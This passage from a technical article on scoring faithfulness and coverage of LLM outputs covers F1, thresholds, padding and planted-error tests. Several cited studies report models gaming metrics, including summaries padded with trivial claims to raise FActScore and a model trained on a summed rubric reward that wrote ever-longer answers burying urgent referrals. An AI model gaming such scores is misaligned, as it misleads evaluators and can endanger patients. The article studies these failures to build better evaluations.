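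The last two rows come from single quizzes of 30 questions, so the figures are rough. The instruction also can't be the cause of every failure, because ChatGPT-5-mini found nothing under the ordinary prompt either when the facts were scattered slightly differently. The other three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) lost no more than two points on stated facts at full length. Mohammadi's similar instruction, tested on answers based on short texts, removed nearly all unsupported claims but few correct answers. Such instructions are worth using, but tests of them should include questions that the source answers.

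### When every relevant fact is known

To measure how much a cautious answer leaves out, an evaluator needs a full list of what it could have included. Santillana got one from Formula 1 timing data. Fixed rules extract all the facts relevant to a decision about tyres, which are the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The benchmark has 7,253 cases from 157 races, and the main comparison used a sample of 207. Each model received the data for a case and explained the decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Another model then extracted the claims, and a program checked them against the data.

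Precision here is faithfulness, and recall is coverage of the relevant facts, counting only correct statements. The F1 score combines the two and is low when either is low.

| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
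| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

Santillana's main example is Grok 4.3 in Portuguese, which has the highest precision and the lowest F1. That reversal depends on small margins, since Grok leads GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001 and the five lowest F1 scores are within 0.04 of each other. In English, Grok has the best F1. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are stronger evidence. In both Spanish and Portuguese, it has the lowest precision but the highest F1, with a clear lead in recall, so ranking by precision alone would put the most informative model last. DeepSeek-V3.2 also moves from last place to third in English when recall is included.

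No model came close to the extreme case of output C. Even Grok's Portuguese explanations averaged 4.3 claims, compared with 11.7 for Claude's.

Santillana repeated the test with US weather forecasts, where the relevant facts are the temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. The most precise of the five models again did not have the highest F1 in any language. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.864) and by far the highest F1 (0.857). But the most precise model, Grok, never had the lowest F1. Santillana considers the effect milder here because a forecast has fewer facts to omit.

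When asked to summarise a whole race, the models failed in the opposite way. They wrote long summaries with many claims that the data couldn't confirm. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of only 0.49 and a recall of 0.42. A coverage score alone would have missed most of what was wrong with these summaries.

Santillana tried a prompt that asked for every fact the data supported, to test whether the models had been brief because nobody had asked them to be thorough. In English, average recall across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini improved, but Grok dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that writing more did not add the missing facts and mentions a loss of precision, but the published precision figures stayed level or rose.

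Grok's drop is so large that it may be partly a measurement error. Santillana reports that in some runs the claim extractor failed and the program recorded zeros, which changed a ranking until he repeated the scoring. A failed extraction lowers recall and can leave precision unchanged, which is the pattern here. He doesn't link that fault to this experiment, but the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

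The scores also correlated only moderately (0.55) with a separate model judge's verdicts on 120 explanations, and no human judged the texts. A second claim extractor from another company produced the same ranking of models, so the choice of extractor probably isn't the problem. A content filter blocked about a third of the English inputs for Grok and DeepSeek, which makes their English scores harder to compare with those of the other models. The paper also gives the test season as 2025 in some places and 2026 in others.

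The program's most important limit as a faithfulness measure is that it checks only the types of fact on its list. In one case, the data showed that a driver had protected a teammate but did not name the teammate. A model said the teammate was Verstappen and that the move had helped him in the title fight. Neither detail came from the data, but the explanation still got a perfect precision score because the extractor had no category for such claims.

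### Raising the share by padding

A writer can also raise the share of supported claims by adding more of them, without removing any inventions. Suppose output B gains ten claims that the record supports, such as "The patient attended a visit" and "The pain is in a joint". Its share rises from 6/10 to 16/20, but it still contains the false X-ray, the penicillin allergy and the other two inventions.

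The share approaches 1 as the padding grows. If s of n claims have support, the number of extra supported claims needed to reach a target share t is

m = (tn − s)/(1 − t).

B would need (9 − 6)/0.1 = 30 trivial claims to reach 90%. Splitting statements too finely can accidentally raise the score in the same way. If a program splits "the right knee hurts" into "a knee hurts", "a joint hurts" and "the pain is on the right", it counts one true statement three times.

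Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious facts, which raised its FActScore from 54% to 83%. A version that repeated easy facts in different words scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% with obvious facts. They also falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then added sentences of this kind. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. A developer who trained a model on the share of supported claims alone would reward both padding and brevity.

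Their remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The program gives each claim a weight of

−log P(claim | statements true of almost anyone),

where the statements are of the type "this person exists". An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and therefore a weight near 0. The program then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With this filter, the obvious biographies scored 36% and the repetitive ones 22%, while ordinary biographies scored 50%.

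The filter should remove the ten trivial claims from the padded version of B and return its score to about 6/10. It would not remove specific but useless facts. If the visit record begins with the clinic's address, telephone number and opening hours, B could copy them all, and each would count as an informative, supported claim.

### What to report beside the share

Padding changes the share of unsupported claims but not the number, so an evaluation should report both. Counting contradicted and unverifiable claims separately makes the number more useful, because readers may tolerate some additions that the source doesn't mention, but few will accept a contradiction.

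| Output | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6/6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6/10 |
| B with padding | 16 | 2 | 2 | 16/20 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 |

Counting supported claims still treats all errors alike. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions in a paragraph and then change or delete the most important fact. In one example, the altered answer calls Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%, because it was one of about 22 claims. Deleting it left the score almost unchanged, at 82.8%.

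One proposed check labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim. It flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Nobody had verified the unaltered answers beforehand, so some of those flagged probably had real errors. The check is therefore better for choosing which outputs a person should read than for rejecting them automatically. It also can't detect missing facts. It flagged 42% of the answers with content deleted, slightly less than the share of unaltered answers.

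A detail's importance to the question also differs from the harm an error in it could cause. If a colleague asks what is wrong with the patient's knee, the penicillin allergy is a side detail, but it could change which drug the patient gets years later. Before an evaluation of medical notes begins, a clinician should decide which kinds of error are serious. A clinician might count errors about the allergy and the X-ray as serious, but not those about the blood pressure, which would give B two serious errors with or without the padding.

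The evaluator can then report both the average number of serious unsupported claims per output and the proportion of outputs with at least one, because the average alone can hide occasional dangerous notes from a usually accurate system. Neither figure distinguishes A from C, since both have no unsupported claims. The number of supported claims does distinguish them, but it also ranks the padded version of B above A, so it can't replace a coverage score.

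## Combining support and coverage into one verdict

An evaluator with a faithfulness score and a coverage score often still needs one verdict, for instance to rank twenty systems or choose between two. Evaluators commonly add the scores, take their harmonic mean (F1), or reject outputs that score below a minimum. None of these methods works well if unsupported content raises the coverage score.

In the knee case, output A scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.6 for answerability, while output B scores 0.6 and 1. Any rule that treats the two scores alike therefore gives A and B the same result. Giving faithfulness more weight would put A ahead, but each invented answer would still raise B's answerability. Supported coverage avoids this by counting only the eight questions that the record answers and crediting only supported answers. It gives A and B 6/8 each and C 2/8.

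| Rule | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of faithfulness and answerability | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| Equal-weight sum of faithfulness and answerability | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| F1 of faithfulness and supported coverage | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Equal-weight sum of faithfulness and supported coverage | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| Supported coverage, or 0 if any claim is unsupported | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 |

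With supported coverage, every rule puts A first. The rules disagree about B and C, and the last one reverses their order.

### Reporting the scores side by side

The simplest choice is to keep the two scores separate. A matches or beats B and C on both faithfulness and supported coverage, so it wins without a formula for combining them. B covers more than C but is less faithful, so the choice between them depends on whether unsupported content or omissions matter more to the reader. Evaluators who look for clear wins first may find that few comparisons need a formula.

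Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, kept three scores for summaries. One prompt asks a model to check each sentence for errors, and another asks it to match a list of key facts to the sentences that convey them. The scores are

- faithfulness = sentences without errors / all sentences,
- completeness = key facts conveyed / all key facts,
- conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact / all sentences.

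In their example, a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria scores 33% for faithfulness, 75% for completeness and 66% for conciseness. Two of the sentences convey key facts but only one sentence is free of errors, so at least one faulty sentence earned credit for completeness. To measure supported coverage, an evaluator would have to check that the part of the sentence conveying the key fact is correct.

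Measuring conciseness helps counter padding. If each claim in the knee summaries is one sentence, the ten trivial claims that improve B's faithfulness also lower its conciseness from 6/10 to 6/20.

The TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation track also reports separate scores. TREC is a long-running series of shared evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. In this track, systems answered long queries from a fixed document collection. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of coverage. Strict vital recall is the share of essential nuggets that the answer fully conveys. Sub-narrative coverage is the share of the query's subtopics for which the answer fully conveys at least one nugget.

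To score support, an assessor compares each sentence with the first document it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. "Weighted precision" is the total divided by the number of citations checked, and "weighted recall" is the total divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation, its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A system can raise its weighted precision by leaving doubtful sentences uncited, so weighted recall is the better measure of faithfulness, despite its name.

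### Adding the scores or taking the harmonic mean

Let P be faithfulness and R supported coverage. A weighted sum is

wP + (1 − w)R,

where w is between 0 and 1. It has a fixed rate of exchange. With equal weights, an output can lose 0.3 of its coverage and make up for it with 0.3 more faithfulness, however little coverage remains. A summary consisting only of "The patient's right knee hurts" has a faithfulness of 1 and a coverage of 1/8, so it gets 0.56.

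The harmonic mean is less generous to such outputs. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) gives its weighted form as

F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R).

Setting α to ½ gives F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R). Many papers use a parameter β instead, with β² = 1/α − 1. The one-sentence summary has an F1 of only 0.22, because F1 cannot exceed twice the lower score. A gain in one score can still offset a loss in the other, but the gain needed grows as the falling score approaches zero.

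The TREC track results show how much this matters. Twenty runs (a run is one system's set of answers) have human scores for both strict vital recall and support. The last two columns show what the formulas give for three of these runs, using their published scores, with weighted recall as the support score.

| Run | Vital recall | Support | Equal-weight sum | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
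| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Of the twenty runs, no-llm-refined has the best support and the worst coverage. It would rank second by the equal-weight sum and sixteenth by F1. These rankings are only illustrative, since assessors judged coverage on 22 queries and support on 17.

### F1 in shared evaluations of reports

Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses a language model to grade reports that cite sources, combines nugget coverage and sentence support into an F1 score. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) used it alongside human assessors in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, on reports written from news articles in four languages. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it. A nugget counts as covered only if the sentence that conveys it is supported, so this coverage score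 is close to supported coverage.

The automatic grader may not always apply that second rule. One run of long reports had a nugget coverage of 0.579 with only 7.4% of its sentences supported. Under that rule, those few sentences would have to contain more than half of the nuggets, which seems unlikely. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes Auto-ARGUE's coverage score as needing only the nuggets and the text, which would explain the result. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation with the same framework, in which a nugget earned credit only if the cited documents supported it. Anyone using a score called "nugget coverage" should check which rule the program applies.

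In this case the harmonic mean kept the run's F1 down to 0.120. At the other extreme, a run with 97.1% of its sentences supported covered only 0.9% of the nuggets, so its F1 was 0.017.

Dietz and Yang's *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* reports a similar contrast from another competition graded by Auto-ARGUE. Their best run had a coverage of 0.470, a support score of 0.965, and an F1 of 0.586. Another team's run had almost the same coverage, 0.469, but a support score of 0.036 and an F1 of 0.046. Dietz and Yang's system copied its sentences word for word from the documents it cited, which nearly guarantees support. F1 does not measure whether copied sentences together make a readable report.

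In RAGTIME, human assessors were much stricter than the Auto-ARGUE program. The run with the highest human F1 on short reports had a coverage of 0.227 according to the assessors and 0.498 according to Auto-ARGUE. The two methods ranked the runs similarly (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.62 for F1). However, GPT-5 Mini made about a third of the support judgments behind the human scores because of a dispatch error.

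The published human F1 values also look too low. That same run had a coverage of 0.227 and a support score of 0.550, but its published F1 is 0.145. F1 is a harmonic mean, which lies between the two scores it combines. Averaging F1 over topics can give a value below both average scores, but the published values for the leading runs are all slightly under half of what the formula would give. The calculation may have left out the factor of 2, an omission that would not change the ranking.

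### When nobody knows how much there is to cover

A biography or an answer to a general question has no fixed list of facts, so its recall has no obvious denominator. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses a measure called F1@K, which picks a number K of supported claims that count as complete. If a response has S supported claims, its recall is

R_K = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K,

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of R_K and the supported share. VERISCORE sets K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under comparison.

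A model's score therefore depends on which other models it is compared with. The knee summaries have 6, 10 and 2 claims, so K, the median, is 6. A then scores 1, B 0.75 and C 0.5, even though A leaves out the swelling and the X-ray. If the version of B with ten trivial claims replaced C, K would rise to 10 and A's score would fall to 0.75 without any change to A. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same effect on real responses, where a different pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1.

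When there is a source, the evaluator can set K from it. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives models a list of claims to convey and sets K to the length of the list. In the knee case K would be 8, and A would score 0.857, as it does with supported coverage. But if recall counts all supported claims, whatever they are about, padding can raise it. The padded B would have full recall and 16/20 support, so it would score 0.889, higher than A. Matching each claim to an item on the list prevents this.

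*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does not use K, arguing that a median is a poor estimate of how much a complete response would contain. It reports the number of supported claims and a separate helpfulness score meant to catch correct but irrelevant material.

Responses with no claims need their own rule, because their supported share is 0/0. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives them a precision of zero. For one training method, leaving them out raised the average precision on a set of general questions from 0.101 to 0.781. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give a very misleading idea of the method. Reporting the share of responses with no claims alongside the precision of the rest avoids this.

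### Setting a minimum

A minimum standard on faithfulness prevents an output from making up for inventions with coverage. If the minimum is τ, the rule is

score = R if P ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Coverage doesn't affect the score when faithfulness is below the minimum, and further gains in faithfulness don't affect it above the minimum. If τ is 0.9, B scores 0, but padding it with 30 trivial supported claims raises its faithfulness to the minimum. It then scores 0.75, the same as A, even though it still contains all four invented claims. Setting τ to 1 prevents this, as does the less harsh option of limiting the number of serious unsupported claims.

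FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark for answers based on long documents, uses the strictest form of this rule. In its second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Judges also decide whether each response adequately addresses the request, so that models can't pass with short, evasive answers. A response must pass both tests to count as accurate.

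In one example of a failure on the second test, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the response says that wind energy "is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too". The response doesn't conflict with the report it is based on, but it contains none of the report's specific points.

Output B would fail FACTS Grounding. A would probably pass, and C's result would depend on whether the judges accept two facts as a summary of the visit. The benchmark doesn't measure coverage beyond whether a response is adequate, so A would get the same mark as a summary that also included the swelling and the X-ray. That is good enough for checking that a system isn't evasive, but not for showing which of two adequate systems is more complete.

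A pass-or-fail rule also makes the checker's mistakes matter more. The two judges in the new version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of 320 test responses. Nearly 80% of those responses were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the raters more often than either model, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses.

False alarms in claim-by-claim checking affect long outputs most. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, an output with n claims, all supported, passes with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 89% for six claims but only 30% for sixty. An evaluator who rejects outputs for a single unsupported claim should first have a person confirm that the claim is unsupported. Otherwise the rule will favour short outputs because they give the checker fewer chances to make a mistake.

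### Criteria that must hold together

Rubrics often have dozens of criteria, and developers usually add up the ones an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined in September what such a sum rewards in medical advice. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ), limited to the range 0 to 1.

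Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Because the points for each criterion are added together, an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points with several easy ones.

The researchers tested this before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100. They compared the sum with two alternatives. One groups the same criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The other, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and what would make it fail.

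| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases suggest that changes of about one point mean little. Under the sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one more item and score much higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, but only ProRubric clearly penalised the needless test. An evaluator can run this kind of check on any scoring rule with little effort before adopting it.

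The team then trained the small model Qwen3-4B with each reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
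| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage alone would suggest that training on the sum had improved the model, but its answers had also become about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text. The ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

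The grouped reward has the formula

Σ W_k Q_k / Σ W_k,

where W_k is the total weight of group k, and Q_k is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. An easy criterion earns nothing unless the answer also meets the hard ones beside it. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. One covers recognising an emergency, and an answer fails it by presenting the situation as not urgent, whatever else it contains. Answers can still make up for one failed group with another, because the groups themselves are added.

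Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit did about as well (36.3), as did a single overall score. Length alone didn't cause the loss, since training on the sum with half the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

The researchers also tried keeping the sum and adding one criterion, that the answer address the question and stay within its scope. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Using that criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1. An evaluator should therefore check for missing criteria as well as how the criteria are combined.

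No version trained on a rubric reward reached the untrained model's 54.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The scores depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also generated ProRubric's groups. With GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, grouping still beat the sum, but the plain grouped criteria scored slightly higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3, with 14.4 for the sum).

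These results are only indirect evidence about invented content, because the answers had no source document to be faithful to and many of the additions were correct. The physicians' criteria penalised unrequested material that hid the important advice, whether or not it was true, so a faithfulness score would miss much of what they penalised.

Grouping can be too severe for comparing finished outputs. Suppose an evaluator divides the eight answerable knee questions into history (1–3), findings (4 and 7) and plan (5, 6 and 8). A and B each complete only the history group and get 3/8, and C gets 0. A gets no credit for the suspected sprain, the painkiller or the return visit, because it omits the swelling and the X-ray. A and B also tie unless the evaluator fails the history group for any unsupported statement about the patient's history. Under that rule, the penicillin allergy reduces B's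 score to 0. Groups work best for facts that are of little use separately, such as the name of a drug and its dose.

### Choosing weights from the cost of each error

The weight in a combined score is a judgement about how many omissions are as bad as one invention. Let t be the number of supported items an output conveys, u its unsupported claims, and o the items it omits or gets wrong. If each supported claim conveys exactly one item, as in the knee summaries, the weighted harmonic mean becomes

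F = t / (t + αu + (1 − α)o).

One invention then counts as much as α/(1 − α) omissions. F1 weights them equally, which few people would accept for a medical note. If one invention is as bad as k omissions, α should be k/(k + 1). When k is 4, α is 0.8, and the resulting score is usually called F0.5. On this score, A gets 0.938, and B and C tie at 0.625.

An evaluator can also skip the formula and add up the costs. With an omission as the unit, the cost of an output is

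o + ku.

The penalty is 2 for A, 2 + 4k for B and 6 for C. B's false answers about the swelling and the X-ray count as both errors and omissions, because the reader has a wrong answer and still lacks the right one. By this measure C is better than B when k is above 1, whereas k has to be above 4 under F. The thresholds differ because F weighs errors against the amount of supported content, and B has three times as much as C. The penalty is the better guide when each error does its own harm, as in a patient's record. F is easier to compare across sources of different sizes because it always lies between 0 and 1.

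The two measures also differ on when a guess pays. Suppose a system is unsure of the answer to one of the eight questions, and its guess has a chance q of being right. Under the cost rule, a correct guess saves 1 and a wrong one adds k, so guessing lowers the expected cost only if

q > k/(k + 1).

With k at 4, the system should be more than 80% sure, whatever the rest of its output is like. Under F, the guess adds q to the expected value of t and α to the denominator, so it raises the expected score if

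q > αF.

For A, with α at 0.8, the threshold is 0.75, but for C it is only 0.5. F therefore rewards guessing more in weak outputs than in strong ones, which is the opposite of what most users would want.

FACTS Parametric, a test of short factual questions answered from memory, has the same property. Its F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined to answer more often and had the higher F1 (59.7 against 57.6). F1 rewarded caution in that comparison, but GPT-5 mini, with an F1 of 24.2, would improve its score with any guess that had more than about a 12% chance of being right.

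A single k is too crude when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a clinician counts an ordinary invention as 2 omissions and a serious one as 10, and considers the false X-ray and the penicillin allergy serious. B's total is then 2 + 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 26, compared with 2 for A and 6 for C. Omissions can be weighted differently too. Leaving out an X-ray that the patient still has to book is probably worse than leaving out how the injury happened.

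People find it hard to name such numbers, but they can usually say which of two outputs they prefer. An evaluator can show clinicians pairs like B and C, vary the number of omissions and inventions, and choose weights that reproduce most of their choices. The evaluator should set the weights before anyone sees the systems' scores, because it is easy to find a weight afterwards that favours a preferred system. The evaluator can then recalculate the ranking for a range of plausible weights. If two systems change places within that range, the report should give both orders and the weight at which they switch.

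## Testing the evaluation with planted inventions and omissions

Even a sound scoring rule can reward invention if the grader doesn't apply it properly. To test for this, an evaluator can take good outputs, make one known change to each, and check that every score moves in the right direction. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct score for an output, only which way the change should move it.

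Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, argue that average agreement with human labels can't replace tests with planted changes, because it doesn't show how a model judge responds to a particular change. The right response depends on what is being scored. An added detail should lower a concision score, but it should raise a coverage score if it supplies something important that was missing. When the researchers wrote separate tests for each score, the pass rates on the faithfulness tests ranked 11 judge models much as human labels did (Spearman correlation 0.85). A fixed set of general-purpose tests produced a ranking that barely correlated with the human one (0.10).

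### Matched versions of one summary

The test should start from outputs that a person has checked against the source. Output A from the knee case would work because it contains no invented claims. The table is based on counting only the claims that the record supports.

| Change | Example | Supported coverage | Faithfulness | Joint score | A wrong movement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a supported fact | Leave out the bicycle fall | Falls | No change | Falls | The list lacks the fact, or the grader credits a mere mention of the topic |
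| Invent an answer to a missed item | "Allergic to penicillin" | No change | Falls | Falls | The grader credits answers without checking the record |
| Add a true fact that the record lacks | "No known drug allergies" | No change | Falls | Falls | The grader relies on a key or its own knowledge |
| Add trivial padding | "The patient attended a visit" | No change | Should not rise | Should not rise | The score rewards easy claims or length |
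| Refuse | "I cannot summarise this record" | Falls to 0 | No claims to score | Falls to 0 | The rule for empty outputs is wrong |
| Paraphrase | "Came off a bike" | No change | No change | No change | The grader is noisy or sensitive to wording |

Inventions that contradict the record need a separate version from those it doesn't address, because checkers often catch contradictions more easily. One version should also include the sentence "The record does not mention drug allergies." If adding it lowers the faithfulness score, the checker is penalising an accurate statement about a gap in the record.

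The padding test has to use an output that already contains an invention, because output A's faithfulness is already 1 and can't rise. Adding ten trivial claims to output B raises its F1, calculated with supported coverage, from 0.667 to 0.774. F1 therefore fails this test even with a perfect grader, and it needs one of the earlier safeguards against padding, such as filtering out trivial claims.

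Some padding may raise scores from one checker in particular. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) looked for such padding by collecting word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, then using them to find phrases without factual content that might raise a score. An evaluator can do the same with the outputs that their own checker scores highest.

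### Length and noise

Adding an invented sentence makes a summary longer, and some graders favour length. To separate the effect of the invention from that of length, the evaluator should use the invention to replace a supported sentence of about the same length that answers no item. When the evaluator removes a fact, the same kind of supported sentence should replace it. Padding tests don't need this control, because added length is part of what they test.

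Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs to train small judges in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, but their method is also suited to building tests. One model rewrites a response to reverse its verdict on a single criterion while keeping the style, length and topic the same. A second model must then pick the response that meets the criterion, whichever of the two is shown first. If it fails, the first model tries again.

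The evaluator subtracts each original's score from the score of its changed version and averages the differences. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × s/√n.

The paraphrases show how much scores change when the content stays the same. In the medical rubric experiment described earlier, paraphrasing changed the reward by about one point out of 100. Grading the originals a second time, in the same batch as the altered versions, shows how much of that change occurs even when the wording is identical.

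*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a completeness score for Chinese financial research reports by adding 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports. One judge scored the padded reports 1.4 points lower than it had first scored the originals. But when the same judge graded the unchanged originals again, it scored them 2.5 points lower than the first time. Compared with that second grading, the padding had, if anything, raised scores by 1.1 points.

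The margin of error was about two points either way, so padding could still raise scores modestly. Longer reports generally scored higher, and that trend alone would predict a gain of 3.1 points from 40% more text. The variation between repeat gradings suggests that narrowing the margin to one point would take about 130 reports.

### An illustrative result

The numbers in this example are made up. An evaluator tests 60 visit summaries, each with 14 claims and a list of 12 answerable items. The table shows average scores out of 100, with F1 calculated from the two averages. Suppose the repeat gradings and paraphrases suggest a margin of about 1.5 points on each change.

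| Version | Coverage | Faithfulness | F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 95 | 80.6 | – |
| Paraphrase | 69 | 94 | 79.6 | −1.0 |
| Supported fact removed | 62 | 95 | 75.0 | −5.6 |
| Invention for a missed item | 78 | 88 | 82.7 | +2.1 |
| True fact the record lacks | 78 | 90 | 83.6 | +3.0 |
| Seven trivial claims added | 70 | 97 | 81.3 | +0.7 |
| Refusal | 0 | No score | 0 | −80.6 |

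The evaluation detects omissions, but an invented answer raises the joint score. It adds eight points to coverage, or one item in twelve, so the coverage grader must be crediting answers that the record doesn't support. The faithfulness checker works much better and takes off seven points, or one claim in fourteen. An evaluator who looked only at faithfulness would miss this problem.

True additions lower faithfulness by only five points instead of seven, so the checker probably accepts some of them based on information outside the source. The effect of padding is too small to distinguish from noise here, although the arithmetic for output B shows that it exists.

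The evaluator then gives the coverage grader the record and tells it to credit only supported answers. If the invention now leaves coverage at 70 and still lowers faithfulness to 88, F1 is 78.0, which is 2.6 points below the original. The evaluator should also rerun the other versions, because a stricter grader may reject correct paraphrases.

### Which scores respond to planted changes

Several studies have planted changes of this kind. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) added up to three sentences to model-written explanations of fact-checking verdicts. Some sentences were true but off topic, and others were on topic but unsupported by the evidence. Marinov then scored the altered explanations with four automatic faithfulness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

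| Measure | Original | Three off-topic sentences | Three unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| FactCC | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| G-Eval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

UniEval and G-Eval scores dropped sharply for off-topic sentences but rose slightly for unsupported sentences that fitted the topic. Only FactCC gave clearly lower scores to the unsupported additions. A test that planted only off-topic sentences would therefore have made UniEval and G-Eval look far better at detecting inventions than they were.

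The thesis used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge for G-Eval, and a stronger model might have done better. Marinov did not hold length fixed. A language model wrote the unsupported sentences, and an automatic similarity measure checked that they were missing from the evidence, so a few may have had support.

*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) varied the share of altered sentences in 51 five-sentence summaries of customer service conversations. In one set, the altered sentences contradicted the conversation. In the other, they kept the original fact and added a new one. A typical addition was that a booking cost about as much as a new iPhone.

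| Share of sentences altered | GPT-4, contradictions | GPT-4, added facts | HHEM, contradictions | HHEM, added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 20% | 3.23 | 4.13 | – | – |
| 40% | 2.26 | 3.15 | – | – |
| 100% | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 3.27 |

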